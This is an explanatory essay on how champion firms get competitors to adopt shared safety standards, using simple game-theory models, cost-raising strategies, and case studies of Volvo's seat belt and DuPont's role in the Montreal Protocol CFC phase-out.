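# How champion firms drive competitors to adopt shared safety standards

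## What a champion firm is and why safety standards need one

A champion firm is a company that commits to a safety standard before its rivals do and then works to have them adopt it. A safety standard is a written rule, voluntary or legally binding, on how firms make, test or operate a product so as to limit harm. If the champion succeeds, the result is a shared regime, in which competitors follow the same standard and there is some way to check or enforce compliance. Without this, every firm could sign the standard and nobody could tell which ones follow it.

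Champion firms have emerged in very different industries. DuPont, the American chemical company, supported international limits on its own ozone-destroying chemicals in 1986, and the tuna canner StarKist stopped buying tuna caught with dolphins in 1990. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in the subject. The AI developer Anthropic published a safety policy in 2023, and several competitors then published theirs.

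Electropedia, an online vocabulary of technical terms, gives an official definition of a standard that is narrower than the one above. Its entry for *standard* (2013) describes a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The original payment-card security rules may not qualify, since Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004) carried a single company's copyright. The wider definition is more useful because much of a champion's work happens before any recognised body takes over the rule.

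The word "standard" can mislead lawyers, because in legal writing a standard is open-ended (drive reasonably) while a rule is exact (stay under 60 miles per hour). *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), which argues for governing AI through private standards, points out that technical standards are exact, like legal rules. It also distinguishes standards from the many lists of AI principles, such as fairness and accountability, which give developers little idea of what to do day to day.

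### Compatibility, product safety and organisational practice

Compatibility standards, such as those for screw threads and internet protocols, make products work together. Product safety standards limit the harm a product can do, for instance by specifying how engineers must test a connected car's operating system. Organisational practice standards (Mueller and Yoo call them management standards) apply to the firm itself and cover who is responsible for what, how staff assess risks, and what happens after an incident. The international information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 is one example, and the safety policies that AI developers publish are mostly of this type too.

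Economists have studied compatibility far more closely than the other two, and their results do not fully carry over. In the basic model of *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe 2011), two firms choose between two designs. A firm's payoff is B if it uses its favourite design alone and C if both firms use the same design, plus a bonus D if that shared design is its favourite. As long as C is larger than B, the firms want to match. They may disagree strongly over which design to match on, particularly when D is large, but once one design has won, a firm that ignores it mostly hurts itself, for example by making bolts that don't fit.

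Safety is different because the harm usually falls on customers, bystanders or the reputation of the whole industry. A firm that ignores a safety standard saves the cost of complying and shares the resulting damage with others. Looking for precedents for AI, Karnofsky (2023) similarly argues in *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards* that firms have a clear profit motive to work on interoperability and quality assurance, but that this motive is unlikely to be enough for rules against global catastrophe.

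### How a standard spreads

Farrell and Simcoe describe four ways to reach compatibility: rival designs compete in the market, firms negotiate in a committee, everyone follows a powerful player, or engineers build converters between incompatible systems. Converters have no real counterpart in safety, because a careful firm can't install an adapter that undoes the harm a careless firm does. *Multi-mode standardisation*, by Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind, divides standard-setting into market, committee and government modes. Combining the two lists leaves four routes to a safety standard: market adoption, committee agreement, imposition by a dominant firm, and law.

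In market adoption, one design becomes popular and other firms follow, without anyone deciding for the group. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth this way as the means of connecting devices to local networks. Nvidia's CUDA, a platform for running heavy computation on the company's chips, became an industry standard for training AI models in much the same way. A champion firm taking this route has to make safety something that buyers can see and will switch brands for, which a public pledge tries to do.

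Committees usually reach agreement in a standards organisation, where a champion can propose a draft and argue for it. But adoption stays voluntary even after the vote. Farrell and Simcoe note that these bodies typically lack enforcement power and rely on persuasion and on network effects, the gain each user gets when others use the same thing. Safety rules seldom have network effects. Opponents can also use the process to stall, because most accredited American bodies require a super-majority and a formal reply to any good-faith objection.

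It is unclear how much effect a committee's approval has by itself. Farrell and Simcoe cite a study by Rysman and Simcoe in which endorsement by a standards body led to more citations of the patents involved. Endorsement therefore has some effect, but patent citations are weak evidence that firms would spend money on safety. Wiegmann and colleagues complain that researchers often treat the release of a committee's standard as the end of the process, and that few studies examine how such standards then spread.

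A dominant firm can set a standard without a vote. Walmart pushed the market for radio-frequency identification chips towards a common standard by committing to one specification, and suppliers find it hard to ignore a large customer's choice. This approach is fast, but Farrell and Simcoe note that such dictators "are not always benevolent" and may not know the best technology when they see it. To impose a standard itself, a champion has to be a gatekeeper, a firm whose permission others need to reach customers. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that private designers of software and internet architecture may be in a position rather like a government's, because what they build can restrict behaviour much as a law does.

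Law is the most forceful route to a shared standard, but the one a champion controls least. A government can write a standard itself or make an existing one compulsory. A firm can only lobby, which may take a great deal of effort and still fail. Official sponsorship without compulsion is weaker than it looks. Mueller and Yoo give the example of the Clipper Chip, a standard piece of hardware the US government backed to give law enforcement access to encrypted communications. Few adopted it, a researcher exposed serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

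Most standards spread by more than one of these routes, and the routes can interfere with each other. Wiegmann and colleagues report research by Meyer on European standards in which the prospect of a committee's text becoming mandatory drew in participants who would otherwise have stayed out, making agreement harder and in some cases impossible. A champion that seeks consensus in a committee while asking a legislature to enforce the result may therefore draw opponents into the committee.

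Mueller and Yoo are more optimistic about voluntary adoption than most. They argue that firms choose among competing standards based on how useful they are, so the better ones tend to win, though they list the non-binding nature of standards among the problems to manage. Their argument seems right for Wi-Fi, but it has problems for safety once we consider what a single firm gains by adopting a standard.

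### Why rivals do not adopt unprompted

In a hypothetical market, two firms sell the same product. Adopting a safety standard costs a firm 3. Each adoption also reduces accidents in the industry, which is worth 2 to each firm, even one that hasn't adopted, because accidents scare customers away from both. A firm that adopts alone has to charge slightly more, so it loses another 1 in business to its rival.

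If both firms adopt the standard, each pays 3 and gains 2 from its own adoption and 2 from the other's, for a net gain of 1. If neither adopts, each gets 0. If only one adopts, it gains 2 from the safer industry but pays 3 and loses 1 in business to its competitor, for a net loss of 2. The competitor gains the same 2 plus 1 in extra business, for a net gain of 3.

| | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
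|---|---|---|
| **Firm adopts** | 1 | −2 |
| **Firm skips** | 3 | 0 |

The entries are the firm's own payoffs, and the rival's table looks the same. If the rival adopts the standard, the firm gets 3 by skipping it and 1 by adopting it. If the rival skips, the firm gets 0 by skipping and −2 by adopting. The firm is 2 better off skipping either way, and so is the rival, so both skip and end up with 0 when they could each have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if no one is malicious or stupid and the managers sincerely want the whole industry to adopt.

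With a penalty of 4 for skipping, a firm that skips gets −1 if its rival adopts and −4 if the rival does not, while a firm that adopts still gets 1 and −2. Adopting is now better whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect, because a firm gains 2 by skipping when there is no penalty.

More generally, write *c* for the cost of adopting, *b* for the benefit that one adoption brings to each firm, *s* for the custom that a lone adopter loses and *p* for the penalty. A firm adopts when *p* > *c* + *s* − *b*. A lever, meaning the champion's way of changing its rivals' incentives, has to move one of these numbers:

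- Law raises *p*, through fines or a ban. Control of access raises it too, but there the penalty is losing a network or a market that the champion controls. A platform rule has the same effect when the champion's software stops accepting products that break the standard.
- A public pledge works on *s*. Suppose customers care enough that a lone adopter *gains* 2 in custom from its rival. Adopting alone now pays 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, the firm left behind gets 0, and adoption wins without any penalty.
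- Sharing tools or know-how lowers *c*. With the other numbers as they were, the cost would have to fall below 1 before firms adopted unprompted, which is a lot to ask of free advice.

The model also helps explain where champions come from. Real firms' compliance costs vary, and a firm that could comply for 0.5 instead of 3 would adopt the standard even if no other firm did. It might then benefit from a rule that costs its competitors more, a tactic economists call raising rivals' costs.

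Real competitors meet year after year, not once. Suppose each firm adopts the standard for as long as the other does and abandons it for good once the other cheats. A firm that cheats then earns 3 once and 0 ever after, while a firm that stays honest earns 1 every year. Honesty is at least as profitable if a firm values next year's profit at two thirds or more of this year's. So in theory, repetition can sustain a safety standard without a champion. But each firm must notice quickly when the other cheats, which is easy with nuts and bolts but not with a factory's maintenance records or a company's internal testing. This is why the definition of a shared regime should include checking.

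### Five historical cases

In each case in the table below, a named firm publicly committed itself to a rule, and its competitors later came under the same rule or a similar one. Together, the cases cover four of the levers just described: law, control of access, a platform rule and a public pledge.

The dates in the table mark when each champion committed, and some are more certain than others. DuPont's is clear from Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, and StarKist's from a newspaper report at the time, Deseret News' *Tuna canners net praise with dolphin policy*. Cowell (2000), in *De Beers Tries to Ensure*, reported De Beers's written guarantees on the day the company gave them. Visa's date is less certain. According to a SANS Institute paper (2004), the company's own security programme became mandatory in 2001, but the standard it shares with other card companies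 dates from 2004. For web certificates, the digital credentials that let a browser confirm which site it has reached, the table uses the year in which Apple limited their lifespan and, according to iTnews' *September ushers in halved TLS cert lifespans* (2020), Google followed.

| Champion | Date | Standard | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont (chemicals) | September 1986 | International limits on CFCs, which destroy ozone | Law, through a treaty |
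| StarKist (canned tuna) | April 1990 | No tuna caught in association with dolphins | Public pledge |
| De Beers (diamonds) | March 2000 | No diamonds from African rebel groups | Public pledge, then pressure to expel offenders from the trade |
| Visa (payment cards) | December 2004 | Security rules for businesses that handle card data | Control of access to the card network |
| Apple and Google (web browsers) | 2020 | Certificates valid for at most 398 days | Platform rule |

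All five cases are successes, which are easier to find than failures. A treaty or an industry-wide label leaves archives, court cases and business-school articles, while a firm that proposed a standard, found no takers and dropped it may leave only a press release. The cases can show how a champion gets rivals to adopt a standard, but they provide almost no evidence of how often the attempt works, because the same five successes could have come from six attempts or two hundred.

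Failed attempts to tighten a standard are sometimes recorded. Browser makers and certificate issuers set common rules in a forum that holds formal ballots, and Helme, in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, counts two failed attempts to shorten certificate lifetimes, in 2017 and 2019, before Apple acted alone. Without a record of those votes, the move to shorter lifetimes would look smooth.

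These firms were also very large, so it is hard to separate the effect of going first from the effect of their size. DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity in the mid-1970s, StarKist had 35 percent of the American tuna market, and De Beers controlled 60 to 70 percent of the world market in rough diamonds, according to the Mail & Guardian. A small champion should therefore be cautious about expecting similar results. Competitors may also follow a champion without having been influenced by it. When the rival canner Bumble Bee matched StarKist within hours, it said it "would now implement its plan", so it evidently had one already.

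The largest attempt to gather such precedents for AI came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In May 2023 he offered to pay for case studies of standards that serve social welfare. He asked for failures as well as successes, and gave as an example bond credit ratings, which misstated risk before the financial crisis. *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (Karnofsky, 2024) reports that he received several dozen studies and links to those whose authors agreed to publication. Their subjects include nuclear safeguards, crash tests and doping controls in boxing. Karnofsky had also hoped to publish some general lessons, but released the list without them. The list includes only one of the five cases in the table, payment-card security.

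## Why one firm goes first

In the hypothetical two-firm market, a firm that adopts the safety standard alone ends up 2 worse off than if neither had adopted it. A real champion must therefore either face different costs and benefits than its rivals do or be willing to lose money. The difference matters because a firm that backs a rule for profit will probably stop backing it once it is no longer profitable.

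### A rule that costs rivals more

Economists have worked out the cost-advantage motive in the most detail. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, examined when a firm can profit from a burden on its whole industry. The usual concern in antitrust is predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors leave, then raises its prices. Salop and Scheffman argued that raising competitors' costs is less risky, since the firm doesn't have to lose money first and can profit even if nobody leaves the market. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

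*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) models a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. Each small firm takes the market price as given and keeps producing until one more unit would cost more than it sells for. If a rule makes every unit more expensive to produce, the small firms produce less, some of their customers turn to the dominant firm, and the dominant firm can charge more. In the model, the rule raises the dominant firm's profit if, with its output unchanged, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost.

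In practice a higher price also loses some sales. Write *m* for the champion's profit margin per unit before the rule, *k* for what the rule adds to its cost per unit, *r* for the rise in price, and *N* and *n* for the units it sells before and after. The rule pays when

(*r* − *k*) × *n* > *m* × (*N* − *n*)

The left side is the extra margin on the units the champion still sells, and the right side is the old margin on the sales it has lost.

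Suppose a champion sells 10 million units a year at a margin of $5, for a profit of $50 million. A safety rule adds $1 a unit to its costs and $3 to its rivals'. The price rises by $2.40 and the champion's sales fall to 9.5 million. It makes an extra $1.40 on each unit it still sells, or $13.3 million in total, and loses $2.5 million in profit on the half million units it no longer sells. The right-hand column below swaps the two compliance costs.

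| | Champion complies cheaply | Rivals comply cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost per unit, champion | $1 | $3 |
| Added cost per unit, rivals | $3 | $1 |
| Price rise | $2.40 | $0.80 |
| Champion's margin after the rule | $6.40 | $2.80 |
| Champion's sales | 9.5 million | 9.5 million |
| Champion's profit (was $50 million) | $60.8 million | $26.6 million |

In both columns, the price rises by 80 percent of the rivals' added cost. In Salop and Scheffman's model, that percentage depends on how strongly rivals and customers respond to price. With the champion's own output fixed, it is 80 percent if a $1 price rise would increase the rivals' output by four times as much as it would reduce customers' purchases. If customers can easily do without the product, the percentage is much lower and the tactic fails.

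The champion can gain from the rule even if its own costs aren't low. With the price up by $2.40, its profit rises as long as the rule costs it less than about $2.14 a unit. Salop and Scheffman mention a coal-industry case, studied by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which a large producer allegedly got the miners' union to push up wages across the industry. The large producer also paid the higher wage, but it relied more on machinery than its small competitors did.

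Many safety standards impose fixed costs. A test laboratory or an annual audit costs about the same however much a firm sells. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of the next unit, so it gives small rivals no reason to produce less, but it can still drive them out of the market. An audit that costs $10 million a year comes to $1 a unit for a firm that sells 10 million units and $20 a unit for one that sells half a million. A large firm therefore has an advantage under this kind of standard even if it is no better at safety.

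A rule can make rivals more profitable too if it adds more to the cost of a firm's last units than to its average cost, because the price can then rise by more than enough to cover the added cost. Salop and Scheffman say that "predatory" would then be the wrong word and "collusive" might be closer. A champion may therefore meet less resistance than it expects, while its customers pay more. Their model leaves out accidents, however, so it can't be used to judge whether a rule prevents enough injuries to justify higher prices.

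### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle reached a similar conclusion while working in government. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many regulators already knew plenty, and that industry representatives sometimes worried he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

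Yandle's explanation uses the American laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted them because they removed legal competition for a day. Yandle thought that such lobbying succeeds best when a real public concern, like alcohol, provides the reason for a rule that also moves money to a particular group. Regulators go along partly because simple, uniform rules are easy to enforce. Yandle's oldest example is the London weavers, who in the thirteenth century obtained a clause in Magna Carta that held all cloth in the kingdom to London's dimensions.

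A champion firm may find its Baptists among campaigners or scientists, or it may be both Baptist and bootlegger. But the theory has a weakness as a guide to motive, because almost any rule benefits some company, so a determined observer can nearly always find a bootlegger. Finding one also doesn't make the rule bad. Whether a Sunday closing law reduces drinking doesn't depend on who lobbied for it.

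Forest Reinhardt, a Harvard Business School professor, presented much the same behaviour as a legitimate strategy. His article *Bringing the Environment Down to Earth* (1999) and his book *Down to Earth* (2000) describe several ways environmental spending can pay for itself. One is to change the rules so that competitors have to spend as well, either by agreeing private rules with similar companies or by persuading government to regulate.

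Reinhardt's advice also suits a firm with no cost advantage. A firm that adopts a standard alone wins back the business it lost once a rule raises its rivals' costs to the same level. It wants their costs to rise only as far as its own already have. To outsiders, its lobbying may look the same as that of a firm trying to drive small competitors out of business.

### Motives that need no cost advantage

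A firm may champion a rule because it owns something the rule would lead people to buy. DuPont, for instance, had worked on substitutes for the chemicals that the ozone treaty restricted. Such a firm can profit from new sales even if rivals comply easily, as long as the regulator chooses a rule that its product satisfies and rivals don't find a cheaper substitute.

Sometimes most of the harm falls on one firm. In the two-firm market, a firm with a compliance cost of 3 and lost custom of 1 will adopt alone if its own benefit is above 4. Sweden's state power company, Vattenfall, was in something like this position in the 1950s. According to Vattenfall's company history, it had about 1,500 vehicles, its staff travelled in around 15,000, and travel accidents rose significantly between 1953 and 1954. When Vattenfall asked its vehicle suppliers for seat belts, they showed little interest because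 they thought belts would make motorists believe that driving was dangerous. Two Vattenfall engineers then developed a belt, partly by dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane, and the company began fitting it in 1956. Vattenfall didn't compete with the carmakers, so it wasn't a champion firm in the full sense, but it had a motive they lacked because it employed the people who were getting hurt.

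Protecting the whole industry's reputation is a weaker reason to act alone, because every firm would share the benefit. This reason is strongest for large firms, which have the most sales to lose. Reinhardt's example is the American chemical industry after the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association responded with a shared code, Responsible Care. A careful company had reason to want careless ones to follow the code, since the public probably wouldn't distinguish between chemical companies after another disaster.

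Campaigners can also give one firm a reason to go first by targeting it. They tend to choose a famous brand because its customers can easily switch, as with the tuna brand StarKist. Employees who are hard to replace can also put pressure on their firm by threatening to leave. Once the firm has given in and paid for the standard, it gains if the same campaigners turn to its competitors.

### Did Volvo act on conviction?

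Conviction is the hardest motive to establish. People often cite Volvo's three-point seat belt as proof of it, saying that Volvo invented the belt in 1959 and gave the patent to every carmaker because saving lives mattered more than royalties. Volvo probably did let others use the design, but there is little evidence of how or when, and sharing it did much less to spread the belt than the story implies.

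Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer who had designed ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, applied for a Swedish patent in August 1958. His American patent, *Safety belt*, followed in 1962 and covers a continuous strap running from behind the shoulder to a catch beside the seat and back across the hips. It names Volvo as owner and cites six earlier belts, including a 1955 combination of lap and shoulder straps. It does not offer free use, but patents normally don't, so the omission shows little. A 1966 Ford patent cites it, so at least Ford should have known of the design by then.

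Most of the evidence that Volvo gave away its seat belt patent comes from Volvo itself, decades later. Volvo (2009) describes an "open patent" that anyone could use. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* reports that the company released the design immediately, whereas Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a biography from an MIT programme on invention, places the decision around 1963. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction accepts that Volvo shared the patent, but the earliest account of the gift it quotes is Volvo's from 2009. It traced the famous line about the belt being worth more as a free life-saving tool to a British car website in 2013.

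Volvo may have given up less than it seems. *Patent Pledges in the Automotive Industry* (Slettengren and Wenger, 2023) describes a long "patent détente" in which major carmakers rarely sued each other, even over clear infringement. Charging for the belt could have broken that custom. The thesis also calls Tesla's 2014 promise not to enforce its patents the "initial automotive pledge". Slettengren and Wenger may have overlooked Volvo's offer, though that would be odd for a thesis written in Volvo's home city of Gothenburg, or they may not have counted it as a public pledge of the modern kind.

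Accounts of why Volvo wanted a belt centre on its president, Gunnar Engellau. According to Volvo Cars, a relative of his died in a crash partly because of the shortcomings of an older two-point belt. Vattenfall credits Stig Lindgren, a surgeon who advised the power company on vehicle safety, knew Engellau and suggested the idea to him. Both accounts could be true, and both suggest that Engellau believed in belts. But Volvo also used safety to sell cars. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* quotes a 1936 sales handbook that calls safety the fundamental principle of all construction work.

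### How the belt reached other carmakers

Rivals were slow to fit Bohlin's belt. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, from the German patent office (DPMA), reports that more than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had safety belts by 1961, but many of those belts were probably a different design. Vattenfall says that its own belt, a single diagonal strap, remained the standard in Sweden and several other European countries until the mid-1960s.

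Consumer Reports' *Anatomy of the modern seat belt* records that Ford and Chrysler offered lap belts in the United States in 1955–56, before Volvo's belt existed. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968. Those rules did not specify a design, so many carmakers fitted separate lap and shoulder belts even though the three-point belt was nearly a decade old, according to AAA Northeast. Columbus Air Force Base's *From scorn to worn* notes that continuous three-point belts became compulsory for the 1974 model year. West Germany required belts in new cars from January 1974.

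The carmakers had told Vattenfall they feared losing customers, and Volvo's own customers did resist the new belt at first. A free patent lowers the cost of adopting the belt, but it could not have done much about this fear, which was the main obstacle. A legal requirement for all new cars largely removes it, since buyers who dislike belts can't buy a new car without them.

Besides sharing the design, Volvo presented a study of 28,000 accidents at an American safety conference in 1967. The study found that belts cut injuries by about 50 to 60 percent, and Volvo says the world began to take notice then. The study may have helped the case for stricter rules, but Congress had acted the year before.

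Getting people to wear the belts took further laws. West Germany made wearing them compulsory in 1976, but DPMA reports that use rose from around 60 percent to over 90 percent only after the country introduced a 40-mark fine in 1984.

### Inferring a motive

A firm's own account of its motives is weak evidence, because the firm would probably give the same account whether or not it was true. The firm's actions and their timing are stronger evidence.

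Timing is the easiest thing to check. A firm that supports a rule before it has a cheap way to comply is taking a risk, while one that changes sides soon after finding a substitute looks more like the dominant firm in Salop and Scheffman's model. Volvo's case depends on when it opened its patent, which is disputed. If it did so in 1959, it did not yet know whether belts would sell. If it waited until 1963, it had already met customers' resistance and was launching the belt in the United States, where belts in other makers' cars would have made its own seem less strange.

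Internal documents can be better evidence of motive if managers wrote them before the public announcement, for colleagues who had to act on them. But a manager who wants to do the right thing may still have to justify it to the board as good business, so a memo that forecasts profits doesn't rule out conviction. A memo that forecasts a loss and recommends going ahead anyway would be strong evidence of conviction. The published case for Volvo's generosity rests on retrospective accounts and includes no such memo.

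A firm that wanted a safety rule to raise its rivals' costs would want the rule to require its own technology, and would keep that technology expensive. Volvo shared its patent instead, so it was probably not seeking a cost advantage over other carmakers. It may have wanted a better reputation. The industry patent specialists whom Slettengren and Wenger interviewed about the patent pledges by Tesla, Ford and Toyota tended to suspect less than altruistic motives.

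The best evidence of a champion's motives comes when the rule starts to hurt it. Suppose the invented firm's compliance cost rises from $1 to $2.50 a unit while the price and its sales stay the same. Its profit falls to about $46.6 million, below the $50 million it made with no rule. If it backed the rule for the cost advantage, it should now ask for a delay, an exemption or a weaker rule. If it keeps supporting the rule, it has another reason, which may only be to avoid the embarrassment of a public reversal. Dropping support is therefore stronger evidence about a firm's motives than continuing it.

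A firm acting on conviction may also give up money it could easily have made, and Volvo appears to have done so. American patents then lasted 17 years from grant, so Volvo's ran until 1979. From the 1974 model year, federal rules required its competitors to fit a belt that the patent plausibly covered, which gave Volvo the best chance it would ever have to charge for the design. According to Volvo Group, the rest of the industry used it "without payment or claims". This account comes from the company, and the patent détente might have kept Volvo from charging anyway, but the forgone payment is still better evidence of conviction than anything Volvo has said about its motives.

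## Backing a binding law: DuPont and the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that General Motors developed as refrigerants in the 1920s. They don't burn, have low toxicity and were cheap to make, so manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans and insulating foam and to clean electronic parts. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity in the mid-1970s and a majority share in the United States.

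DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for twelve years before it began to support them in 1986. In 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production. For that to happen, DuPont had to persuade its customers, competitors and several governments.

### Twelve years of resistance

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science and joined other producers in spending $3–5 million on research. According to Greenpeace's hostile case study *Du Pont*, the company also pledged in a June 1975 advertisement to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed that the chemicals endangered health by depleting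 ozone.

Consumers began turning away from CFC aerosols before Congress acted. Johnson Wax gave them up in 1975, other brands followed, and federal agencies then phased out most of what remained. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, trace the later weakness of the CFC business to this episode. American factories had too much capacity, and prices rose no faster than inflation for more than a decade. European producers, such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem, kept selling to aerosol makers because their governments had rejected the American approach. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. The national rule therefore raised DuPont's costs without restricting its foreign rivals, which is the opposite of what a champion wants.

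DuPont supported some regulation. Irving Shapiro, the lawyer who became its chairman in 1974, thought the chemical industry's habit of fighting every bill was counterproductive. DuPont helped draft the 1976 law on testing new chemicals, and in 1980 it broke with its trade association to support a law that made companies pay to clean up hazardous waste. It was less willing to accept limits on its own products. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend the limits on CFCs beyond aerosols, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC producers and the industries that bought from them.

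The pressure soon eased. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and it stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". As long as CFCs were still on sale, a firm that offered only the more expensive substitutes would have lost its customers.

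### Changing sides in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Existing models had predicted a slow decline over many decades, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or a natural process was the cause. The "ozone hole" nevertheless revived political interest in the issue, and EPA officials began saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating.

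Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, two scientists in DuPont's Freon division, reviewed the evidence in June 1986. New uses in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales, and the company expected growth of several percent a year to continue indefinitely. Growth at that rate would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. Steed and the director of the Alliance both believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted.

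Joseph Glas, the head of the Freon division, announced the new policy in September. DuPont's position statement (1986) did not concede that CFCs were doing any harm. Glas argued that scientists could not yet specify a safe rate of growth and might take decades to resolve the question, and that it would therefore be prudent to limit emissions in the meantime. He asked for a protocol under a United Nations convention because "only cooperative action among countries will be effective", and he mentioned trade and economic fairness as well as the environment.

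Glas also wrote in the statement that neither the market nor regulators had given firms a reason to commercialise substitutes, but that with the right incentives substitutes could be on sale in volume in roughly five years. This estimate mattered more than the statement's argument, because the industry's best defence until then had been that nothing could replace CFCs. Regulators could not easily have tested that claim, since chemical companies held most of the knowledge needed to do so. Maxwell and Briscoe observe that the case for phasing out CFCs was much stronger once the largest producer had abandoned the claim.

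### Bringing customers and competitors along

DuPont first tried to persuade its customers. It worked through the Alliance, a lobby it had helped create to resist regulation, and delayed its own announcement until the Alliance had made one. DuPont's planners expected the substitutes to cost 5 to 10 times as much as the main CFCs, but a refrigerator contains so little refrigerant that this would barely affect its price. If a $600 refrigerator holds $1 worth of CFC, a tenfold price rise adds $9, or 1.5 percent. Manufacturers worried more that the new chemicals would make their existing equipment useless, so they cared most about the timetable.

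Other chemical companies were harder to persuade. Steed lobbied them through the trade association, but European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough and wanted a rule that only it could meet. They eventually accepted limits on world production, but only at levels that allowed some growth. Their suspicion was reasonable but apparently wrong. DuPont led the development of substitutes, yet it did not expect to manufacture the most important one until the end of 1990.

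The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, went further than DuPont had proposed. *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues* (Hembra, 1989), from Congress's General Accounting Office, gives the schedule. Production of the main CFCs would freeze at 1986 levels from July 1989, then fall by 20 percent by mid-1994 and by 50 percent by mid-1999. The EPA had wanted to end production within ten years, and DuPont had wanted twenty or thirty.

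DuPont supported the compromise partly because it feared a faster domestic law. Its support also depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European firms an advantage. Even then, DuPont did not agree that the cuts were necessary. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* quoted a DuPont spokeswoman who saw "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment" and no need for a treaty to impose cutbacks.

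### Testing the substitutes together

After the treaty, producers competed to sell substitutes but worked together to check whether the substitutes were safe. Two joint programmes, PAFT on toxicity and AFEAS on environmental effects, began in late 1987 and early 1988. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, counts thirteen founding members from around the world and seventeen by the mid-1990s.

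The main candidates to replace CFCs were their close chemical relatives. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still contain chlorine, but their hydrogen makes them break down lower in the atmosphere, so less of the chlorine reaches the ozone layer. The most common, HCFC-22, has about 5 percent of the ozone-destroying capacity of the CFC used in most refrigerators. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine.

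Hembra describes three tiers of toxicity tests. The first covers the immediate effects of breathing, swallowing or touching a chemical, and the second covers repeated exposure, including effects on genes and on development before birth. Together they take up to a year. The third tier, which looks for cancer and other effects of lifetime exposure, takes three to four years, most of the five years in Glas's estimate. A firm had little reason to pay for this testing alone when its competitors were developing the same compounds.

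Pooling the tests lowered every member's cost of complying but made the results harder for the government to obtain. PAFT's rules barred individual members from disclosing test information unless national regulations required it. When the EPA asked American producers for their data in December 1987, two of the seven did not supply it, and one of those two eventually referred the agency to PAFT's chairman. The EPA did not meet PAFT's members to discuss the programme until March 1989. Most of the candidate substitutes were already on the official list of existing chemicals, so anyone could sell them in any quantity without an EPA safety review. Hembra urged the agency to use its legal powers to demand the unpublished studies. The industry was probably doing the tests properly, but for more than a year the public had no way to check.

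### The phase-out pledge of March 1988

In February 1988 three American senators asked DuPont to honour its 1975 promise. Heckert refused in a letter on 4 March, writing that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland had been the panel's only industry member. He and Steed recommended that DuPont give up CFCs almost entirely, and management agreed within a week. On 24 March the company announced that it would end production.

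DuPont's vice-president for external affairs had argued that another producer would make the announcement if DuPont did not, and that DuPont should get the credit. DuPont did get credit from the EPA, whose head praised the decision and which gave the company an award in 1990. Rival producers were less impressed. ICI's Mike Harris told a trade magazine that the eventual end of CFCs had already been "quite clear". The customers who had followed DuPont into the Alliance were alarmed because they owned equipment worth billions of dollars that would still need CFCs for servicing.

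Falkner regards the pledge as the turning point, because it split the business coalition and made it easier for governments to consider a complete ban. In December 1988 Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer, also endorsed an eventual phase-out, and in April 1989 it set itself a deadline of 1995. CFCs provided only about 0.5 percent of Hoechst's turnover, and the company was already moving towards more profitable products. Its change of position helped the German government argue for a faster timetable in Europe, where Britain and France had been resisting one. The European Community adopted a phase-out target of 2000 in March 1989, and President Bush did the same a day later, on the condition that safe substitutes were available.

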